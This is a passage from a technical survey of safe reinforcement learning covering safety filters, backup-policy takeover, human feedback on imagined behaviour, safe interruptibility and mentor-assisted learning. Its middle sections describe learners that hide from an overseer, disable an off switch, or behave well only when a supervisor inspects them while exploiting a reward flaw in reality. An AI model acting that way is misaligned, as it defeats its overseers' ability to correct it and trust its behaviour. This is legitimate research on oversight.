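The filter is only as reliable as the world model's predictions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that world models can hallucinate in unfamiliar situations. The filter may then overestimate safety and miss even kinds of failure it was trained on. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares the predictions with what the robot observes and makes the filter more cautious as the errors grow.

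*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (November 2026) still describes these filters as not fully reliable. It also notes that a filter can distinguish only what the summary preserves. If the summary omits whether the planks are rotten, the filter has to either reject sound planks or accept rotten ones.

The same question of timing arises for language-model agents that carry out tasks with tools. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to check each action before it runs and choose whether to continue, ask for clarification or stop. The training data mark three steps in each harmful run: the first at which the risk is visible, the one at which the agent breaks a rule, and the last at which stopping still prevents the harm. Suppose an agent copies personal records at step 5 and puts them in a public folder at step 7, and an outsider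 opens them after step 9. The checker should let the agent continue before step 5. At steps 5 and 6 it gets the most reward for asking for clarification. From step 7 it gets the most reward for stopping, and at step 9 it gets a reward only for stopping.

A language model labelled the data, and other models wrote new harmful runs to fill gaps in it, which avoids much of the human labour in the formula above. On five benchmarks, the checker scored 53.0 on Youden's J, compared with 46.2 for a rival open-source system. This measure is the percentage of harmful cases caught plus the percentage of harmless cases let through, minus 100. A score of 53 could mean that the checker catches 80% of harmful cases and lets 73% of harmless ones through, in which case it would miss a fifth of harmful cases and fall well short of preventing every catastrophe.

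### Takeover by a backup policy

If a safe but unambitious policy already exists, it can replace the human overseer altogether. On the bridge, it might simply brake. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, let such a backup policy, μ, take over when the learner's action looks much more dangerous than its own. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated probability of ending up in an unsafe state if the learner takes action a in state s and the backup acts from then on, with later failures discounted. The backup takes over if

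Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η,

where Q(s, μ) is the estimate when the backup acts from the start, and η is a small threshold.

Suppose the learner's steering at the narrowest point carries a 5% risk and the backup's braking a 0.1% risk. The difference is large, so the backup takes over. If the robot is already tipping over, the risk may be 99% whatever it does. The difference is then zero and the learner stays in control, whereas a rule based on the risk alone would call the backup even though it couldn't reduce the risk. The backup only has to be safe from the states where runs begin.

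Wagener and colleagues proved that the discounted probability of failure during training is at most

Q(start, μ) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and σ allows for errors in the estimates. With exact estimates and η = 0, the learner is as safe in training as the backup. With γ = 0.99, a backup that fails 1% of the time and σ + η = 0.0001, the bound is 2%. If σ + η is 0.01, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing, so the estimates have to be very accurate.

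Training treats each takeover as the end of the run, with a reward of −1, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can be used. If the finished policy's return in this modified problem is within ε of the best possible, its failure probability without the backup is at most ε above the training bound. But with rewards between 0 and 1 per step and γ = 0.99, returns can reach 100, while a probability cannot exceed 1. A policy whose return is just 1 below the best possible therefore has no safety guarantee without the backup. The guarantee during training does not depend on how well the learner has learned.

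The method can also rule out the best policy. If the backup would override the best policy with (discounted) probability P, the learner's return may be lower than that policy's by as much as 2P/(1 − γ) + ε. With P = 5%, the first term is 10% of the maximum possible return. A fast route across the bridge might be safe for a skilled driver but not for a backup that can only brake, so the learner would never get to practise it.

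In tests on a simulated point robot and a running robot, the method led to far fewer safety violations during training than standard constrained methods. One rule for the running robot looked only one step ahead. It prevented every violation during training, but the final policy was consistently unsafe once the rule was removed. Wagener and colleagues think this rule sometimes left the learner with no acceptable action. The guarantee requires at least one acceptable action, because otherwise the learner may settle on a policy that collects rewards and then ends in a takeover. Rules that looked several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe without intervention.

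*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) also has a teacher policy take over during training, but adjusts the takeover threshold according to how safe the learner has been recently. This reduces takeovers as the learner improves. The adjustment may be risky where catastrophes are rare, since a long period without a catastrophe does not show that the learner would avoid one.

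### Asking about imagined behaviour

Blocking requires the overseer to react before the action takes effect. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, which avoids this time pressure by asking people about behaviour that has not happened. The system first learns a model of the environment from recorded runs. It then generates imaginary runs, and a person labels their steps as good, neutral or unsafe. The system trains a reward model on these labels. The learner acts in the real environment only once the person is satisfied with the reward model.

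The system chooses the run τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how useful the run would be as a question, p how realistic it is, and λ how much realism counts. Reddy and colleagues used four versions of J:

- **Uncertainty:** runs on which several copies of the reward model disagree.
- **High predicted reward:** runs that the reward model rates highly, perhaps wrongly.
- **Low predicted reward:** runs that it considers unsafe, so that the person can confirm this.
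- **Novelty:** runs unlike those already labelled.

Asking for low-reward runs produces examples of catastrophes, which a careful learner in the real world does not provide. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the reward model recognised every unsafe state and the learner never entered one. The baselines recognised none, and their learners failed 75% of the time. However, the labels came from simulated users, and the environment model learned from random actions, which would include falls if the learner were on a real bridge.

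*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced both with real people. The task was to collect three apples in a three-dimensional arena with open edges. Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring the arena while trying not to fall off. Others spent 10 hours watching short clips generated by the learner's model and drawing a curve for each to show how good or bad every moment was. The learner then compared 128 random plans in its model, carried out the first 50 actions of the best one and planned again.

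A standard reinforcement learning agent fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls in training, all due to contractors' mistakes while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every run with a fall from the data and repeated the process, the finished learner was about as safe as before, so it could learn to avoid the edge from nearby examples without seeing a fall. ReQueST's learner collected only two apples on average, while the standard agent collected all three.

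The human labour required is still high, at 170 hours for one small arena, though most of this time went into ordinary exploration that many people could do in parallel. Dividing the work is harder if only a few experts can explore safely, as with flying a helicopter. Rahtz and colleagues also describe a robot that holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor. Nothing looks wrong until the robot opens its grip, so people have few nearly unsafe states to label. Practising with plastic cups might help, if what the model learns transfers to porcelain.

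## How being overridden changes what an agent learns

When an overseer overrides a learner, the environment responds to a different action from the one the learner proposed. Saunders and colleagues note that frequent blocking in effect changes the rules of the game. In the lava grid of Abel and colleagues, a learner that tries to step into a pit stays on the same square and receives a large penalty, but it cannot tell whether the human or the grid was responsible. It learns about an environment that includes the overseer, which may differ from the environment it faces later.

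### Two routes and an overseer

Suppose a robot can take a safe route with a reward of 10 or an unsafe route with a reward of −100. Whenever it picks the unsafe route, the overseer diverts it to the safe one, and it earns 10. What the robot learns depends on whether the program credits the 10 to the unsafe route it picked or the safe route it took.

| Which action gets the credit | Learned value, safe route | Learned value, unsafe route |
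|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 10 | 10 |
| Executed action | 10 | Whatever it was at the start |
| Proposed action, minus a penalty of 5 per diversion | 10 | 5 |

If the robot credits the reward to the action it proposed, it has no reason to prefer the safe route once the overseer leaves. If it credits the executed action instead, it learns nothing about the unsafe route, so its choice depends on its starting estimate of that route's value. If the estimate was 0, the robot takes the safe route, but only by luck. If it was 20, the robot proposes the unsafe route every time, and experience never corrects the estimate.

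*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) uses a program called a shield to replace unsafe actions. The method assigns the reward to the executed action and optionally punishes the proposed one. Without the punishment, the learner need not learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield must stay in place. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the value network on the executed action, not only the proposed one. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) explains that on-policy algorithms must store the proposed action because they learn only from the current policy's own actions. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions chosen by something else, so they can store the executed action and treat the safety filter as an expert.

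The problem is worse with steering angles. If a filter limits steering to 5 degrees, proposals of 6, 20 and 40 degrees all lead to the same movement and the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. The estimated value is flat beyond the limit, so a method that improves the policy by following the slope of the value gets no signal to steer less. In the paper's simulated quadrotor example, the policy settled on an unsafe action, and the filter's correction of it was not the best safe action. Building the filter into the policy doesn't solve this, because the filter's output stays the same as the proposal moves further past the limit.

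A penalty proportional to the square of the correction restores the slope. With a weight of 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 for a proposal of 6 degrees, 2.25 for 20 and 12.25 for 40. A fixed penalty would be the same for all three. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which proportional penalties often worked better than fixed ones or none.

In the two-route example, any penalty above zero makes the robot prefer the safe route. But the robot has learned that diversions are bad, not that the unsafe route reduces the reward by 100, and it can also avoid diversions by avoiding the overseer. Suppose the penalty is 5 and the overseer steps in by mistake on 30% of safe trips, which makes the safe route worth 8.5. If a detour behind a wall reduces the reward by 1 but hides the robot from the overseer, the safe route with the detour is worth 9. The robot therefore learns to hide, and the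 overseer can't divert it if it tries the unsafe route from there.

A learner that isn't penalized for interventions may seek them, as the HACO car did when its training left out the penalty for takeovers.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), asked how a learner could avoid both kinds of bias. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for fetching one from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. This lowers the average reward for fetching boxes to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

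Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change of policy, not as part of the task. In state s, the robot follows

θI(s)π_INT + (1 − θI(s))π,

where π is its own policy and π_INT the one it follows when interrupted, such as "stop moving". I(s) is the probability with which the designers want an interruption in that state, and θ scales it down. This has the same form as the gate in "Who decides when the expert takes over", with θI(s) in place of g(s).

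A learner is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π_INT, some schedule raises θ to 1 while the learner's own policy approaches the one that would be best if there were no further interruptions. If the warehouse robot were safely interruptible, it would keep going outside no matter how often someone had carried it in.

Whether an algorithm has this property can depend on one term in its update. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods for learning values. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, they move Q(s, a) toward

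- r + γ max Q(s′, a′) in Q-learning, with the maximum over all actions a′;
- r + γQ(s′, a_next) in Sarsa, where a_next is the action actually executed next.

If the overseer forces a poor action in s′, Sarsa includes it in the value of going there, while Q-learning uses the best action available. Orseau and Armstrong give an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. The learner can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, for a discounted total of 1.8, or move back and forth between two states and earn 1 per step, for a total of 2. In the second state, an interruption forces an action that earns 0. If that happens at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay, while Q-learning still learns to move. Their Safe-Sarsa avoids this with a small change to Sarsa, using an action drawn from the learner's own policy in the update instead of the executed one.

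The proof for Q-learning requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often. If the overseer always interrupted in some state, the learner would never see what its other actions do there, so θ has to stay below 1 and rise slowly. For example, the learner can explore at random with probability 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, with θ set to 1 − 1/√n. The probability of an uninterrupted random action is then 1/n, and the sum of 1/n over all visits grows without limit, so the learner never stops taking uninterrupted random actions.

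On the hundredth visit, however, θ is 0.9, so one interruption in ten does not take effect. On the ten-thousandth visit, one in a hundred still does not. That failure rate is tolerable in a warehouse but not at the edge of a bridge. The proof also assumes that the learner can get from any state to any other, so it does not apply if the robot can fall into a river it cannot leave.

Orseau and Armstrong proved a weaker version of the property, in which the shortfall vanishes only on average over time, for an idealised learner that can master any computable deterministic environment. No computer could run this learner, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently capable agent must resist interruption. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New Paper: Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) describes the work as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building agents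 that do not resist correction by their operators. It remained unclear whether methods that search directly for a good policy could be made safely interruptible.

### Algorithms that ignore overrides and algorithms that adapt

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) took up that question with a more general model. They add one function, P(a | π, s), to the usual description of a task. It gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the learner's policy is π. Without an overseer, this is the policy's own probability for a. The function can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers an overseer who inspects the policy before letting it act. It covers worn motors and other damage as well.

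A learner can respond to overrides in two ways. It can steer toward states with less oversight, for example by disabling an off switch, or it can change its policy so that the overseer sees no reason to step in. Langlois and Everitt worked out which algorithms do either:

- **Q-learning** does neither. It converges to the best policy for the task without overrides.
- **Virtual Sarsa**, which makes the same change as Safe-Sarsa, converges to the same result.
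- **Empirical Sarsa**, which uses the executed next action, takes future overrides into account but not an override of the current action. It may therefore avoid states with oversight.
- **Evolution strategies**, which vary the whole policy and keep changes that raise the total reward, can do both.

In one experiment, the learner chooses between a real task and a simulated one, but gets the other task 10% of the time. Both tasks have a flaw in the reward. Doing the task as intended earns 2 in reality and 0 in simulation, while exploiting the flaw earns 3 in reality and 1 in simulation. Before the learner acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the run and the learner loses 3.

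The other two experiments used small grid worlds. In one, the learner could disable its off switch on the way to a goal. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions were random. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules of the first task.

| Algorithm | Choice of task | Exploits the flaw in | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
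|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Both | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Both | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Both | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Reality only | 2.7 | Yes | No |

Doing both tasks as intended would have earned a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies earned more with a policy that behaved well in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. They found this policy in all 100 training runs, which required only a search for higher reward and no reasoning about the supervisor.

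The whisky result has the same cause as the off-switch result. An algorithm that ignores the overseer's overrides also ignores the whisky's effects on its actions. But the designer can choose which changes count as overrides. If the program credits the action that the learner chose before the whisky altered it, Q-learning treats the whisky's effects as part of the world and learns to avoid the whisky. The first two rows of the two-route table show the same choice for the overseer's overrides, which become part of the world only if the program credits the proposed action rather than the executed one.

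Q-learning reliably ignores overrides only if it has tried every action in every state, as Orseau and Armstrong's proof requires. In the two-route example, the agent would have to take the unsafe route and lose 100, perhaps many times. If the overseer always prevents this, the theorem does not apply, and the unsafe route keeps its starting value. Ordinary random exploration does not help, because the overseer can override the random actions too.

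### Which behaviour a designer should want

An algorithm that ignores overrides has no incentive to hide from the supervisor or disable the off switch. It also makes mistakes in the reward visible. Q-learning did worst in the simulation task, but Langlois and Everitt consider it and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable there, because the supervisor keeps catching them misbehaving and can see that the reward is wrong.

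The drawback is that such a learner doesn't adjust even when it should. The warehouse robot keeps going out in the rain, and somebody has to fetch it every time. Orseau and Armstrong do want a robot to adjust to scheduled interruptions. If the operators switch it off at two every morning, it should not resist, but it should first put down whatever it is carrying.

Learning to anticipate overrides works better when the filter will stay in place permanently. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe controllers that repeatedly push against a limit while the filter corrects them, which makes the movement jerky. A drone trained without the filter followed its path poorly once the filter was on, while one trained with the filter and a penalty for corrections flew more smoothly and accurately. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that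 the policy learns strategies that avoid needless overrides. A penalty may not be necessary. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a filter, without any information about it, can eventually perform as well with that filter in place as one trained to account for the safety constraints.

A learner that adapts to its overseer also adapts to the overseer's weaknesses. Saunders and colleagues describe the failures of their Road Runner Blocker as adversarial examples that the learner had found. It is therefore reasonable for a learner to anticipate interventions from a filter that has no blind spots and that the learner cannot switch off or evade. If the overseer is a person with a stop button, it is probably safer for the learner to ignore the interruptions, as long as the person keeps supervising it.

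### When the overseer leaves

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured how much a learner can come to depend on its overseer in *CBF-RL*. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles while a filter changed any unsafe velocity to the nearest safe one. Some versions also received a penalty for unsafe proposals. The table shows success rates in 1,000 random test environments.

| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
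|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The robot trained with only the filter did worse once the filter was removed than a robot that had never had any protection. The penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the last column. The filter prevented collisions during training, which the penalty alone did not do. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar dependence. When tested without a shield, policies trained with one scored lower and had more safety violations than policies trained without one.

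A penalty may not be enough in crowded spaces. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) trained three simulated robots to cross an arena with four obstacles. Robots trained behind a filter with a standard algorithm reached all their goals, but without the filter they collided in 98.3% of runs. With Yang and colleagues' combination of filter and penalty, robots still collided in 44.0% of runs. Only 11.4% of them reached their goals, because every route passed close to something and incurred the penalty.

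Learning only from executed actions reduced collisions to 8.0%. But when Gadipudi and colleagues tested that policy with 16 robots in the arena, robots collided in every run. The filter had left hardly any near-collisions in the training data, just as an expert's recordings of the bridge contain nothing from near the edge.

Their remedy resembles DAgger, but the learner never acts in the dangerous states. A program generates situations in which robots are about to collide, the filter computes a safe action for each, and the policy learns to copy it. Combined with learning from executed actions, this eliminated collisions in the three-robot tests and reduced them to 7.0% of runs with 16 robots. For robots that set their velocity directly, Gadipudi and colleagues also proved that small errors do not accumulate. If the filter limits a robot's speed towards an obstacle's safety margin to α times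 the remaining distance, and the policy exceeds this limit by at most ν, the robot can enter the margin by at most ν/α, however long the run. With α = 2 per second and ν = 0.1 metres per second, that is 5 centimetres.

In tests with real drones and no filter running, all the drones reached their goals without contact in 17 of 18 flights. However, this filter is a formula that uses exact positions, so it can label any number of invented near-collisions, while a human overseer would have to judge them one at a time.

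## Errors that cannot be undone, and asking for help

A no-regret guarantee, such as DAgger's, allows the number of mistakes to keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than the number of steps. This offers little protection when one mistake can be irreversible. Suppose a robot makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps, an error rate of 1%, and each mistake has a 5% chance of putting it in a river permanently. It survives all 10,000 steps with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If it makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps, the error rate falls to 0.1%, but the chance of survival falls to about 5 × 10^−23.

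Some measures of regret do not capture the loss from an irreversible error at all, because they compare the learner with a better policy only on the states that the learner itself reached. Once a robot is at the bottom of a river, every action is equally useless, so it makes no further mistakes and its average regret falls with every step it spends there.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes the basic difficulty as the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner has no information about which is which.

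Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a similar example with two possible environments. In one, action *a* earns a reward of 1 per step and action *b* leads to a trap, a state that earns 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. A learner that starts with action *a* 70% of the time falls into the trap 30% of the time in the first environment and 70% of the time in the second. Whatever the percentage, the risk of falling into the trap is at least 50% in one of the two.

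Most theory avoids the problem by assuming the learner can recover from every error, for example because somebody puts it back at the start after each run. Kosoy points out that algorithms that rely on this assumption explore at random and eventually enter every trap they encounter. Other work assumes the learner knows in advance which actions are fatal, or has a policy known to be safe. The remaining option is to let the learner ask for help from somebody, called the mentor in this literature. In Kosoy's example, one question is enough if the mentor never picks the fatal action.

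### Survival as the objective

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, built a model around survival. At each step t, the learner sees a state s_t and either acts or queries the mentor, in which case it carries out the mentor's action. The payoff μ_t(s, a) is the probability that action a in state s avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The chance of surviving the whole run is the product of the payoffs, and the learner's regret is

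μ₁(s₁, m₁) × … × μ_T(s_T, m_T) − μ₁(s₁, a₁) × … × μ_T(s_T, a_T),

where m_t is the action that the mentor would take in s_t. If the mentor's actions would give a 99% chance of survival and the learner's give 97%, the regret is 0.02.

Plaut and colleagues require this total to go to zero as the horizon grows, which they call subconstant regret. The share of steps with a query must also go to zero. A longer run can be safer, even though risk only accumulates as a run goes on, because the learner's settings depend on the horizon. A learner set up for a million steps takes smaller risks at each step than one set up for 10,000.

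The learner never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply an answer from one state in another. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization: what the mentor would do in a similar state is nearly as safe as what the mentor would do here. Formally, there is a number L such that for any two states s and s′,

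|μ_t(s, π_m(s)) − μ_t(s, π_m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′),

where π_m is the mentor's policy. With L = 0.1 per metre, copying the mentor's action from a state one centimetre away changes the chance of surviving the step by at most 0.001. The mentor's action may still change abruptly. A mentor who passes a puddle on the left from one spot and on the right from the next does not violate the assumption if both ways are safe.

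### Why a perfect mentor may not be enough

Plaut and colleagues proved that asking for help can fail even with local generalization. For any learner whose share of queries goes to zero, there are problems in which the mentor is certain to survive but the learner's chance of survival goes to zero as the horizon grows. This holds even if the learner knows L and all the states in advance.

In their construction, the states are random points on a line from 0 to 1, and there are two actions. They divide the line into equal sections and toss a coin for each section to decide which action is perfectly safe there. The other action is most dangerous in the middle of the section and harmless at its ends, so neighbouring sections can differ without violating local generalization. A query in one section reveals nothing about the others, so the learner can only guess in sections where it has not asked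 for help.

With more sections, the learner's queries reach a smaller share of them, but the wrong action also becomes less dangerous because each section is narrower. The proof therefore uses more sections than queries but fewer sections than steps. With L = 1, a million steps, 10,000 queries and 100,000 sections, at least 90% of the sections never get a query, so the learner picks the wrong action on about 450,000 steps. An average mistake lowers the chance of survival by only 2.5 in a million, but together the mistakes reduce it to about 32%. With a billion steps, a million queries and 32 million sections, the chance of survival is about 2%.

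### When asking works

The mentor's policy in this construction can switch between the two actions thousands of times along the line. Plaut and colleagues obtained a positive result by requiring the mentor's policy to belong to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. They measure the set's simplicity in two ways, each defined here for two actions.

The VC dimension is the largest number of states on which the set of policies can produce every possible combination of actions. Suppose each policy has the form "steer right if the robot is to the left of x, otherwise steer left", with a different x for each policy. In any single state, some policies steer right and others steer left. But no policy steers left at one position and right at another position further to the right, so the VC dimension is 1.

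The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on any deterministic learner by choosing each state after seeing the learner's earlier answers, even though some policy in the set is always right. It is infinite for the steering policies, because the opponent can keep placing the robot in the middle of the interval where x might still lie and declaring the learner's action wrong.

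The guarantee requires either a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension with smoothed states. Smoothing prevents an opponent from placing the robot exactly. With a smoothing parameter of σ = 0.1, for example, the robot is at most ten times as likely to be in any region as it would be if its position were uniformly random. At the next step, it then has at most a 10% chance of being in a strip that makes up 1% of the bridge.

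The algorithm works as follows:

1. An engineer replaces the set of policies with a finite list that approximates it and gives each policy on the list the same weight.
2. At each step, the learner queries the mentor with a small probability p. It then lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. If it does not query, it draws a policy at random according to the weights, and that policy proposes an action.
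4. The learner finds the nearest earlier state in which the mentor, when asked, chose that same action. If this state is too far away, the learner queries the mentor, does what the mentor would do and stores the answer. Otherwise it carries out the proposed action.

The weights limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the distance test limits how bad each one can be. If the threshold is r, a mistake lowers the chance of surviving that step by at most L × r. Plaut and colleagues also show that the total drop in the chance of survival is at most the sum of the drops at the individual steps. A thousand mistakes that each reduce the chance of survival by at most 0.00001 therefore reduce it by at most one percentage point in total.

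If a single number describes the state, the bound allows T^(1/3) mistakes, each with a loss of T^(−2/3) (ignoring constants and logarithms). For a million steps, that is 100 mistakes at 0.0001 each, or 0.01 in total. For a billion steps, it is 1,000 mistakes at 0.000001 each, or 0.001 in total. The learner makes more mistakes as the horizon grows, as in ordinary no-regret learning, but the loss per mistake falls faster than the number of mistakes rises. Over the same range, the share of steps with a query falls from 10% to about 3%.

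For states on a line, Plaut and colleagues also give an algorithm that can learn the steering policies even if an opponent chooses the robot's exact position. It divides the line into short intervals, queries once in each interval the robot enters, and repeats the answer throughout that interval. After using an interval a set number of times, it splits the interval in half and queries again in any half without an answer. The algorithm's bound has no hidden constants. With L = 1, a line of length 1 and a single switch between actions, one choice of settings queries on at most 15.8% of a million steps and loses at most 0.004 in survival. Over a billion steps, it queries on at most 2.8% of steps and loses at most 0.00013.

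### From survival to reward

A delivery robot has to deliver parcels as well as avoid irreversible errors. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to reward in environments without resets. The learner and the mentor start from the same state and run separately for T steps, and regret is the difference in their expected total reward. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the regret is T − 1, so regret includes the reward lost after an irreversible error.

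The proof has three steps, which the paper calls reductions:

1. Start with an algorithm that learns the mentor's action after every step, in a setting where mistakes are harmless. Let it learn only from random queries on about k of the T steps. This multiplies its bound on mistakes by at most T/k.
2. Add the distance test. The bound on the loss of survival is now the number of mistakes times L times the threshold distance.
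3. Use the same algorithm for reward, without any changes. Its regret in total reward is at most T + 1 times the bound on the sum of its survival losses.

The third reduction is surprising, because a robot could avoid the river by standing still and earning nothing. It works because the learner never sees the payoffs, so the same behavior has to satisfy the survival bound for every payoff function that fits local generalization. Some of these functions measure the chance of moving into a particular set of states, such as the far end of the bridge. A learner that nearly matches the mentor on all of them must reach roughly the same states, and it also takes mostly the same actions there.

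A fall can still raise the total cost by as much as T, as in the river example, where the recovery cost was of order T. But a wrong action in a familiar state changes the next-state probabilities by at most L times the threshold distance, so it adds little to the chance of a fall.

The average regret per step and the share of queries both shrink roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions of the state. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing this factor to 0.1 takes 10^(2n+2) steps. That is 100 million steps for the robot on the bridge, whose state has three dimensions, and 10^22 steps for a state with ten. For the 25 × 19 images from the kart game, with one number per pixel, it is 10^952.

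This scaling comes from the number of small regions needed to cover a space with many dimensions, since each region may require its own query. Irreversible errors are probably not the cause. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in a similar setting where the learner can recover from every error. Starting with recorded data from the mentor could help a lot. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because producing the list of policies takes a lot of computation.

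### Learners that assume the worst

An older approach uses Bayesian inference instead of distances. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent meant to avoid disasters that its designers could not define. The agent starts with a set of models of how the world might work, assigns each a probability, and updates the probabilities as it observes more. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

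An agent that plans for the worst case avoids trying anything new, so it sometimes lets a mentor act. It samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities, then calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The mentor acts if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero.

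Their safety theorem is about events that have never happened. Suppose the robot has never left the bridge. The set of models includes a grim one that matches the real world until the robot leaves the bridge and then gives zero reward forever. Nothing observed on the bridge can distinguish the two, so the probability of the grim model stays at a fixed fraction c of the true model's. If β is high enough to include the grim model, leaving the bridge has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or defers to the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time by its own action is at most

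(1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the true model's initial probability. With c = 0.01 and w = 0.001, β has to be 99.99999% to bring this down to 1%. Letting the mentor act for a while at the start can raise w considerably.

Nobody has to tell the agent what a disaster is, which is an advantage over a Blocker that learns from labelled catastrophes. But the theorem applies equally to harmless events, so a very pessimistic agent will also avoid useful novelties until the mentor has shown them to it. The theorem also covers only first occurrences, so it no longer applies to falling into the river once the mentor has fallen in. Cohen and Hutter's results on reward and deferring hold only in the limit, with no bounds for runs of finite length, and the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models.

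Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, applied similar caution to imitation without rewards or resets. Their learner keeps a set of plausible models of the mentor and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the mentor for help. If one model steers left 70% of the time and right 30%, and another does each half the time, the learner steers left with probability 50%, right with probability 30%, and asks for help with probability 20%.

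One example is a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The clients leave for good if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The learner starts with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it made 487 queries on average and never lost a client.

The general theorems are much weaker. One shows that the sum of the cubed query probabilities over an infinite run is finite, which still allows the query probability to fall as slowly as 1/√t, or about 2,000 queries in the first million steps. Another shows that events which are very unlikely under the mentor stay unlikely under the learner, but its bound is weak even in a favourable case. With two actions, a learner that starts out giving the mentor's true policy a probability of 50%, and a typical level of caution (α = 0.005), the bound for a 100-step run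 is informative only for events with a probability below about 10^−9,000 under the mentor. In practice, it only separates things the mentor would never do from everything else. There is also a chance of up to 1% that the learner drops the true model from its plausible set, in which case the bound does not apply.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* makes stronger assumptions and gives a stronger guarantee. Kosoy's learner has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the mentor, and there are finitely many states and actions. The mentor must never enter a trap and must choose the best long-term action with at least some small probability. The learner picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it for a while. It takes an action itself only if the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis the learner has not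 yet discarded. Otherwise, it delegates the step to the mentor.

Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, so the learner can end up far better than its mentor. A mentor who chooses at random among safe actions would be good enough. Regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4), where γ is the discount factor, while the number of delegations grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). With γ = 0.9999 (a horizon of roughly 10,000 steps), these factors are 0.1 and 10. Both bounds also contain constants that grow roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so they quickly become useless as hypotheses are added.

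| Method | What the learner needs | What the mentor must do | Promise | Bound for finite runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking in unfamiliar states | A simple set of policies that includes the mentor's, and exact distances | Be safe, since the learner only matches the mentor | Nearly the mentor's chance of survival and average reward | Yes, but poor in many dimensions |
| Pessimistic agent | Sets of models that include the true world and the mentor | Avoid the catastrophe | At least the mentor's reward in the long run, probably without unprecedented events | Only for safety |
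| Cautious imitator | A set of models that includes the mentor | Make the catastrophe extremely unlikely | Extremely unlikely events stay unlikely | Yes, but very weak |
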